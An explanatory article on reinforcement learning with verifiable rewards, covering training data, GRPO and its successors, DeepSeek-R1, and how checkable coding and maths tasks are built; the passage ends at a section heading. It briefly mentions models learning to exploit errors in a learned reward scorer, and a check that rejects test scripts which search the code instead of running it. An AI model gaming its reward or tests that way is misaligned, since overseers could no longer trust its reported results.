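# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, synthetic data and the meaning of "training data"

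## Training data before reasoning models

Training data is the material from which a machine-learning model learns. Until 2024, the term mainly meant a very large body of text, most of it copied from the public web, when applied to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, still start from such text. They also learn from their own attempts at problems whose solutions a computer can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers also use synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. A list of web sources therefore covers less of a model's training than it once did.

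### Learning from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and average about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model predicts the token that follows a passage of text. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. After training on a great deal of text, it gives most of the probability to "right" and some to "around" and "back", which are also reasonable endings.

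The training program scores each prediction by the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next word is "right" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.7. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because the document already contains the correct next token. This is why a recipe blog or a forum argument can serve as training data, and why developers wanted as much text as they could get.

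Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but isn't always helpful. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as a web page might. Developers correct this in post-training, which covers all training after pre-training. Before late 2024, the material for post-training came largely from people. Trainers wrote good answers to sample prompts for the model to imitate. Other people compared pairs of the model's answers and marked the better one. Developers used these ratings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used its scores to train the language model to produce such answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* describes the two kinds of data as "human demonstrations and preference comparisons". Both sets were very small compared with the pre-training corpus.

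### The older mixture

Most of the corpus came from web crawls, collections of pages that automated programs copy as they follow links. The best known is Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of pages, including some that have since disappeared from the web. More than 60% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 relied on it, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*. Jesse Dodge, a researcher who studies training datasets, told Scientific American that such crawls pick up blogs, company sites, news outlets, Wikipedia, Reddit, government pages, voter-registration databases and compilations of pirated material.

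Few developers of leading models published the exact proportions of their training data. Meta did so for LLaMA, a family of models it released in February 2023. The paper *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the following mixture for a corpus of about 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words.

| Source | Share of training text | Passes over the source | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
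| Common Crawl, English pages | 67% | 1.10 | 3.3 TB |
| C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl | 15% | 1.06 | 783 GB |
| GitHub (program code) | 4.5% | 0.64 | 328 GB |
| Wikipedia, in 20 languages | 4.5% | 2.45 | 83 GB |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 85 GB |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 2.5% | 1.06 | 92 GB |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2% | 1.03 | 78 GB |

Common Crawl and C4 draw on the same archive, so 82% of the text the model trained on was crawled from the web. Meta also chose how many times to repeat each source, as the column of passes shows. It went through Wikipedia and the books more than twice but through only about two thirds of the code, so Wikipedia, at 83 gigabytes, had the same weight in training as a code collection four times its size.

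Before training, Meta's software removed duplicate lines from the crawled pages, dropped non-English pages and filtered out low-quality text. Meta also trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages, and discarded those that did not resemble references. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the pre-training corpus as "essentially the whole web or at least a massive portion of it". That description fits what crawlers collect better than what a model trains on.

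Smaller sources may have mattered more than their shares of the training data suggest. LLaMA's largest version trailed Chinchilla and PaLM on a broad test of academic knowledge. Touvron and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that the cause was a shortage of books and academic papers. LLaMA was trained on 177 gigabytes of them, while the other two models were trained on up to two terabytes of books.

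This general pattern has continued since reasoning models appeared. Natural English web text is still the largest component of the pre-training corpus of *K2-V2* (2025), an openly documented reasoning model. Its developers used 99 snapshots of Common Crawl to build that component.

### "Publicly available" data

By early 2023 Meta and OpenAI were both using the phrase "publicly available data" to describe their training corpora, but only Meta named the datasets. "We only use publicly available data", wrote Touvron and colleagues at Meta, distinguishing LLaMA from models with private or undocumented sources. They wanted a corpus compatible with open release. A month later OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's sources as "publicly available data (such as internet data)" and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI withheld all further detail about how it had built the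 dataset, citing competition and safety.

In *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), OpenAI still wrote, "We primarily rely on publicly available information", and listed standard research datasets, web crawls, material from partners and feedback from people. Its help page defines publicly available information as information that is "freely and openly accessible on the internet", including public forum and blog posts, and adds that OpenAI does not intentionally gather data from sources known to be behind paywalls. In a privacy document of August 2025, OpenAI (2025) again put publicly available data first, together with partners' data, but noted that it increasingly uses its own models to generate synthetic data for training future ones.

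Critics had already objected to the phrase on other grounds. Axios' *For AI firms, anything "public" is fair game* (2024) compared it to "finders, keepers", because it can sound as though the company has permission. "That phrase confuses people," Ed Newton-Rex, a developer of AI audio systems who had resigned from Stability AI, told Axios. "It's probably designed to confuse people." The Benton Institute, in its digest of the article, noted that the phrase resembles "public domain", a term for works that copyright no longer protects.

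Newton-Rex's guess about motive is hard to test, but the ambiguity is real, as LLaMA's book collections show. Touvron and colleagues describe the Project Gutenberg books as being in the public domain, but describe the other collection, Books3, only as part of a "publicly available dataset". Anyone could download either one, but that does not determine the rights to the books (the law has its own definitions of public data). Outsiders could see the difference because Meta had named the collections. In December 2024 Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* reported that AI developers were not required to reveal their exact sources, and that OpenAI, like most of its competitors, did not.

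### How much human text there is

Because this training method works better with more text, researchers have asked when the text will run out. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a widely cited forecast for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and revised it thoroughly in June 2024.

The revised version uses the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines can reach. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these central figures gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each factor, has a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone holds an estimated 130 trillion tokens, more than ninety times LLaMA's whole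 training mixture.

Much of this text is too low in quality to help. Villalobos and colleagues judged from other groups' experiments that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is usable without much loss of performance. But a model can benefit from training on good text several times, which they treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock after both corrections at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

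The largest datasets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. The full model combines this trend with a projection of the computing power available for training. Its median date for a single training run to use the entire stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Some developers "overtrain", which means giving a smaller model extra text so that it is cheaper to run. They would use the entire stock by 2027 at five times the standard ratio of text to parameters, and by 2025 at 100 times.

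The 2022 version had put the date for high-quality text at 2024. Villalobos and colleagues attribute the shift to two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised their estimate of the supply of high-quality text fivefold. Repeating text for several passes did little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. In less than two years, the date moved by four years, mainly because ideas about what counts as usable text had changed. The forecast reflects the assumptions of its time and has wide margins of error.

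Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, keeps the estimate of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens of human-generated text and still projects that the largest training runs could exhaust this supply before 2030. Its conclusion is more optimistic: "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might". Images, video and synthetic data could fill the gap if training on them proves worthwhile.

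Text written entirely by humans is becoming harder to find. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center study of 10,000 randomly sampled web pages from July 2026, in which one page in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited it. Developers who crawl the web now collect some model-written text whether or not they want it.

### The turn to reasoning models

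Villalobos and colleagues had also considered ways around the limit. Hiring writers would be impractical, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social platforms hold a lot of text, but using it would seriously violate their users' privacy. Synthetic data looked more promising, and in mid-2024 the evidence for it was strongest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can easily verify an answer.

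In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and described its training, which largely rewarded answers that passed an automatic check. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's reasoning training began with tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable material and led to trillions of tokens of generated text.

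A reasoning model has a pre-training corpus too, but it also learns from tasks, verifiers, its own rollouts and other models' text.

A task is a problem with whatever is needed to check the answer. "What is the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 13?" becomes a task once the developer stores the answer, 9, with it. The developer doesn't need to write out a solution for the model to imitate.

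The verifier is the program or model that checks the model's output and returns a score. For the remainder problem, a few lines of code can find the final number in the model's answer and compare it with 9. For a programming task, the verifier may run the model's code against a set of tests. Its scores determine which behaviour training strengthens, even though the verifier is not text for the model to read.

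A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the intermediate steps, that the model writes during training. Training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. A web crawler could not have collected rollouts beforehand, because they did not exist until training began.

Text from other models can enter the training data at either stage. In pre-training, it may be web documents that a model has rewritten. In post-training, it is often worked answers from a stronger model, which the new model learns to imitate much as earlier models imitated the answers of human trainers.

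## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

RLVR works like reinforcement learning from human feedback, but usually replaces the model that predicts people's preferences with an automatic check. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes it as a cycle of sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the model towards the correct answers, and repeating with the same questions.

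### One training step

A training step begins when the program draws a batch of tasks. Suppose one of them is the earlier problem of finding the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 13, with the stored answer 9. The program inserts the question into a template. In the template for its first reasoning model, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own marked section, but did not tell it how to reason.

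The model then writes several rollouts for the same task, say eight. The program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the rollouts differ. One rollout may use the fact that the remainders of powers of 7 repeat every twelve powers to reduce the problem to 7⁴ = 2,401, and arrive at 9. Another may use the same cycle but miscalculate the remainder of 100 divided by 12 as 8 instead of 4, and arrive at 3.

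The verifier returns 1 for each rollout whose final answer is 9 and 0 for the others. Developers often ask the model to put its answer in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting, so a simple search can find it. For programming tasks, a common rule gives 1 only if the code passes every test, but Lambert notes some setups give partial credit. This kind of check doesn't assess the reasoning.

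The program now has eight texts and eight scores. It calculates how far each score lies above or below the group's average, a quantity called the advantage. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in the better rollouts become more probable in their contexts and tokens in the worse ones become less probable. The calculation resembles pre-training, where the program raises the log-probability of each token in a document. Here the text is the model's own rollout, and the advantage multiplies the adjustment, so a negative advantage reverses it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) treats imitation of example answers as the special case in which the multiplier is always 1.

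Every token in a rollout normally gets the same multiplier, so if the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, training makes the mistake more probable too. This matters less over many rollouts, because steps that usually lead to correct answers gain more than steps that seldom do. Developers can also score each step separately, which worked better in *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments but required a second trained model to do the scoring. The model in training may learn to exploit such a scorer's errors.

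### The objective and the group comparison

Training tries to increase the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a task drawn from the training set, y is a rollout generated by the model with parameters θ, r is the verifier's score, and E is the average over tasks and rollouts. When scores are only 0 or 1, J is the chance that one attempt at a randomly drawn task succeeds.

Many developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model:

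J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is the reference, usually a frozen copy from the start of this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible text. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which helps protect its general abilities but limits how much it can change. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. In later training runs of thousands of steps, DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. Some newer methods omit the KL penalty.

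The most widely used way to compute advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training. The advantage of rollout i is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts at the remainder problem are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, apart from rounding. Other results give different weights:

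| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

A rare success gets a large push, and so does a rare failure, in the opposite direction.

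Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the final score from an unfinished rollout. This network is usually about as large as the model itself. The final score is hard to predict for a reasoning model, which may later contradict what it wrote early in the rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two algorithms on MATH, a set of competition problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly matched it after tuning. This suggests that GRPO mainly helps by reducing the compute and tuning needed.

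GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on the size of each change. Training programs often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and after the first update the rollouts come from a slightly outdated model. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and clips this ratio. With a limit of 0.2, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a failed rollout stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

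### Why difficulty has to track ability

When all eight attempts succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The task then has no effect on the model, apart from any drift penalty, even though its rollouts used as much computing power as a useful task's would. The same happens when all eight fail, even if one attempt was nearly right.

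If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is one half and 90% when p is one quarter, but only about 8% when p is 1% or 99%. Doubling the group to sixteen attempts raises that 8% to about 15% but takes twice as much compute.

A task's usefulness also changes during training. DeepSeek tracked one model's accuracy on MATH problems at five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%. After the early steps, the model would have learned little more from a training set of only the easy problems. Developers therefore need tasks that the current model solves only some of the time, and they have to keep finding harder ones as it improves.

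### From STaR to Tülu 3

Training a model on its own successful reasoning predates the current algorithms. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning for thousands of questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. The final model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times as large that was trained to give answers directly.

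The loop eventually stalled because the problems the model failed added nothing to its training. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as though there had been no hint. Unlike present-day RLVR, STaR discards failed attempts instead of making them less probable, and it restarts from the original model in each round.

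DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, in *DeepSeekMath*. The company trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 rollouts for each. A trained reward model scored the answers, so this was not yet RLVR in the strict sense. Two experiments with a smaller model help to explain the later design. Training on correct answers from the current model worked about as well at first as training on correct answers from the starting model, but much better later, when the two models had diverged. GRPO, which weights answers by their scores and makes bad ones less likely, did better still.

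*Tulu 3* (2024), a family of openly documented models, introduced the name RLVR in November of that year. Its developers added RLVR as a final stage after imitation and preference training. Lambert, one of the developers, recalls that they had planned to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They changed the name because a programming task may have many correct solutions, and a test can verify any of them without comparing it to a single true answer. Lambert counts OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use this kind of training successfully.

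### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers, which a program checked against a stored answer or a set of tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. DeepSeek didn't use trained reward models for R1-Zero because the model might have learned to exploit them.

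The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in Nature, reports that R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The January preprint gave the final accuracy as 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

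The rollouts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward was given for length. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

Memorised test questions could have inflated these scores, since the base model was trained on text from as late as July 2024, after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution, which came to about six million documents in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that paraphrases could have survived. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which took place after the base model's cutoff, so memorisation can't explain most of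 its ability.

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did poorly at general requests. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four stages:

1. DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand long, readable examples of reasoning. Many began as correct R1-Zero rollouts, which people and other models rewrote in a conversational style.
2. A round of reinforcement learning followed on checkable tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
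3. The resulting model wrote many new solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work, and trained the base model afresh on the whole set.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning combined checkable tasks with general requests, which trained reward models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

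| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of readable examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | First reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Base model retrained on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
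| R1 | Second reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

After training on the readable examples, the model scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero in competition mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the gap. The finished R1 scores less than two points higher than R1-Zero, or about half a problem on a thirty-problem exam. The longer pipeline made far more difference to general requests and programming than to mathematics.

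Some of R1's apparent personality also came from the first stage. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often, because DeepSeek chose first-person examples that it thought users would find engaging. According to the supplement to the Nature paper, this style mostly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers and may lead users to trust R1 more than they should.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported in September 2025 that peer review had prompted other changes to the paper. DeepSeek described the kinds of training data and the model's safety in more detail, toned down its human-like descriptions of the model, and put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, not counting the base model. In response to a suspicion that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not copied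 reasoning examples from those models, but that its base model would have taken in any AI-written text already on the web. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not rule out such copying, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the method could work without it. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders can't directly check whether R1 copied OpenAI's models.

### Repairs to the algorithm

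GRPO has many successors, most of which change one or two terms of its formula. The best known is DAPO, which ByteDance released in 2025. *DISPO* (2026) lists DAPO's four main changes, each addressing a separate fault.

DAPO discards uninformative groups, in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, before it updates the model. The remaining tasks all contribute to the update, but the computing power used to generate the discarded rollouts is wasted. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this makes DAPO less data-efficient.

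In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) recover a signal from such groups by making the score depend partly on length. A longer wrong attempt earns slightly more than a short one, especially on hard tasks, and a shorter correct attempt earns slightly more than a long one. Any correct answer still outscores any wrong one. On one 3-billion-parameter model, this method raised the chance of solving a competition problem within 64 attempts from 43.7% under GRPO to 49.1%. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on single attempts at MATH problems with ordinary GRPO.

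A second fault is a loss of variety. As training proceeds, the model may put nearly all its probability on a few familiar continuations, so its rollouts become alike and it stops finding new solutions. Researchers call this entropy collapse. The clipping limit contributes to it because, at a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the push to raise it further, while a token at 50% can rise to 60%. DAPO raises the upper limit, typically to 28%, and leaves the lower one at 20%, which lets the probability of unusual but successful choices rise further. DCPO, another successor, adjusts the limits during training.

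GRPO also gives tokens in long rollouts less weight than tokens in short ones. It averages over the tokens in each rollout before averaging over the group, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. DAPO gives every token in the group equal weight and adds a penalty for excessively long answers.

The verifier scores a whole answer, but GRPO measures change token by token, calculating and clipping a separate probability ratio for each one. These ratios vary a good deal, and the noise builds up over a long answer. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) addresses this mismatch by using one ratio for the whole answer, adjusted for its length. According to *SetPO* (2026), this makes training steadier, especially for long responses. A related method, GMPO, uses a geometric mean, which is less affected by extreme values than an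 ordinary average.

Clipping also stops tokens beyond the limit from contributing to learning, even if they mark the turning point of a good solution. According to *UP* (2026), the probability ratios make training unstable without clipping, but clipping holds back exploration. CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, caps the weight of tokens beyond the limit but keeps them in the calculation. GPPO and SAPO also preserve their contribution. *DISPO* finds that using the same limits for correct and incorrect answers still causes problems in CISPO, and sets them separately.

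Some failures come from outdated rollouts. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, trained models that can run code while they reason. Training collapsed when they made four updates from each batch of rollouts, and generating new rollouts after every update stabilised it. They improved the final score further with "routing replay". Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and the software that trains the model may use different ones from the software that generates rollouts. Routing replay makes the training software use the same sub-networks that were used to generate the rollout.

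Generating new rollouts takes a lot of compute, and every new run has to rediscover what earlier runs found. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a copy of the model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning. In each group of sixteen rollouts, the current model generates fifteen alone. In the sixteenth, the copy replaces a token wherever the current model gives that token a high probability and the copy gives it a low one. These replacements stop after 60 steps. On AIME problems, the method reached higher accuracy than DAPO in fewer steps, but it requires a complete earlier training run.

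No single successor has become generally accepted. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (July 2026), which proposes another replacement, calls the existing variants "largely heuristic", with empirical gains but little theory to explain them. All of these methods keep the basic cycle of attempts, checks and adjustments.

### What one step uses and leaves behind

Much of the material in a training step does not exist until the step begins.

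| Material | Where it comes from | What usually happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, with stored answers or tests | People or programs prepare them beforehand | Developers keep and reuse them |
| Verifier | Developers write or train it beforehand | Developers keep it |
| Model | Pre-training and any earlier post-training | The step changes its parameters |
| Rollouts | The model writes them during the step | The program discards them after one or a few updates |
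| Scores and advantages | The program computes them during the step | The program discards them, apart from summary logs |

Lambert notes that RLVR may make hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set of problems, compared with one or two for ordinary training on example answers. The model writes new attempts on each pass, so the text it learns from keeps changing even though the problems stay the same.

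Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, which makes 512 rollouts per step and about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. A complete list of the questions would include none of these rollouts, and a second run with the same questions would produce different ones. Developers can save rollouts, as DeepSeek did for the third stage of R1, whose 800,000 examples were mostly selected rollouts and totaled about 4.3 billion tokens. Saved rollouts can also be used to train other models.

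The verifier provides very little information. A pass-or-fail score carries one bit when success and failure are equally likely, and less otherwise. At a success rate of 25% it carries about 0.81 bits, and at 1% about 0.08. The correctness scores for one of R1-Zero's steps therefore hold at most 512 bits, or 64 bytes, and those for the entire run hold less than 0.7 megabytes. In pre-training, every token of a document provides a correct answer to learn from, whereas a rollout of 5,000 tokens gets a single score. That score can make the model more or less likely to write something similar again, but it can't supply a solution that none of the model's attempts contained.

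## Where the tasks come from

Most web text has no answer key or test, so it can't serve directly as an RLVR task. Developers get checkable tasks from seven main sources.

| Source | Starting material | What makes it checkable | Status of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums, contests and textbooks | Problems with known solutions | A short final answer, or test inputs and outputs | Published |
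| Code repositories | Software and its history of fixes | Tests that run the software | Public, with generated additions |
| Ordinary web text | Explanations and discussions | A removed passage, hidden among false alternatives | Public, with generated additions |
| Model-written tasks | A short definition or some seed problems | An answer that the model works out | Mostly generated |
| Self-set tasks | Almost nothing | The actual output of a program | Generated |
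| Commissioned environments | Experts' knowledge and copies of commercial software | A grader written for the task | Private |
| Records of use | Customers' and employees' work | The outcome of the work, or a grader added later | Private |

### Forums, contests and textbooks

The simplest source of tasks is problems that people wrote for other people. A developer extracts each question and its solution, then keeps the problem only if software can reliably compare a model's final answer with the one in the solution. Problems with numerical answers meet this requirement, while those that ask for a proof usually don't.

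Requiring answers that can be checked automatically rules out a lot of existing data. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) describes three large collections that earlier RLVR projects mostly left unused. AoPS-Instruct holds about 600,000 question-and-answer pairs from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics, but many of the answers are proofs and some are incomplete. MegaScience has 650,000 pairs from nearly 12,000 university textbooks, but an answer in medicine or economics may run to several paragraphs. For rStar-Coder, a model wrote 1,656,000 new problems based on 37,700 from programming contests. A programming task needs test inputs with correct outputs, and an automatic procedure produced these for only 380,000 of the new problems, or 23%.

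Anyone can read the forum and contest pages. The textbooks are published too, though many university textbooks are only for sale.

A fixed collection of tasks also becomes less useful as the model improves. ProRL, an earlier training project, used 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. After more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training, its 1.5-billion-parameter model always solved or always failed about three quarters of them. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving on the same tasks after about 300 steps.

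Choosing among tasks may help more than adding more of the same kind. In *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 20% of a training set for its diversity, difficulty and influence on the model. Training was 1.85 times as fast as ordinary GRPO on the full set, judged by results on the 2024 AIME, and 1.66 times as fast judged by the 2025 exam. Their method also skips unpromising tasks during training and replays neglected ones, so the selection may not account for the whole speedup.

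### Software repositories

A code repository holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. On GitHub, the best-known host, users report faults in "issues", and programmers propose changes in "pull requests", often with new tests. An issue and the pull request that resolved it make a natural task. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and the tests check its solution.

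SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, introduced this method for testing models, and SWE-Gym applied it to training, with about 2,400 tasks from 11 repositories. The hard part is getting old versions of software to run, because each may need different supporting programs. People had to do much of this work by hand. SWE-Gym's environments take up 6 terabytes.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order: they got the current version of a project working first, then broke it. Their pipeline has five steps:

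1. They took the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and dropped those with fewer than 1,000 stars on GitHub, along with the 12 repositories that SWE-bench uses for testing.
2. An AI agent installed each project and ran its tests, in at most 100 steps. A person checked the instructions, confirmed that more than 80% of the tests passed, and saved the installation as a Docker image, a package that holds the software and everything it needs to run.
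3. Programs and language models introduced bugs into the code.
4. The pipeline ran the project's tests on each altered version and kept a bug only if at least one test that had passed now failed.
5. A language model wrote a bug report from the altered code, one of the failing tests and the output of the test run.

The result was 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories. Creating them cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one person's labour. Tasks from the same repository share an image, so the whole set needs only 295 gigabytes of storage.

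| How the bug arose | Tasks | Candidates that broke a test | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model inserted a bug on request | 17,887 | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| A program altered the code by rule, such as deleting a loop | 15,641 | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| The pipeline combined several bugs | 10,092 | 96.9% | not compared |
| A language model rewrote a function from its description | 4,173 | 35.0% | 8.8% |
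| A language model undid an old pull request | 2,344 | 33.8% | 9.2% |

For the last column, Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful solutions to each kind of bug, then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had checked. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so only the bugs inserted on request were clearly worse. The copies learned by imitating solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the experiment compares the tasks as sources of examples. Reinforcement learning might rank them differently.

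Developers disagree about whether artificial bugs are as useful as real ones. *SWE-smith*'s larger model, trained on 500 solutions, scored 28.2%, about eight points more than SWE-Gym's. But SWE-Gym's score came from its own developers, who used different agent software. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compares the two sets of tasks under the same training procedure and reports that SWE-smith did slightly worse, despite having about twenty times as many tasks. It concludes that real data is inherently more effective. This comparison is fairer, but the two sets also come from different projects, and the paper introduces a competing collection of real tasks. The small gap between undone pull requests and rule-made bugs in the table suggests that a bug's origin matters less than the paper's conclusion implies.

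By 2026 agents could do most of the installation work, so companies could return to real pull requests on a much larger scale. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them to about a million. For each one, a model separated the tests from the fix. An agent then built the environment and wrote a short script, which had to fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. If the original tests were not easy to run, the agent could write its own. Another check rejected scripts that searched the source code for expected words instead of running it.

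This process produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories, about a quarter of them in Python. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python. Alibaba also applied the method to its flagship model at the time, Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Other developers describe similar work. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages, built after better tools raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000, from thousands of repositories. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes mining GitHub for real tasks and then using the SWE-smith software to make more.

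### Web text with a passage removed

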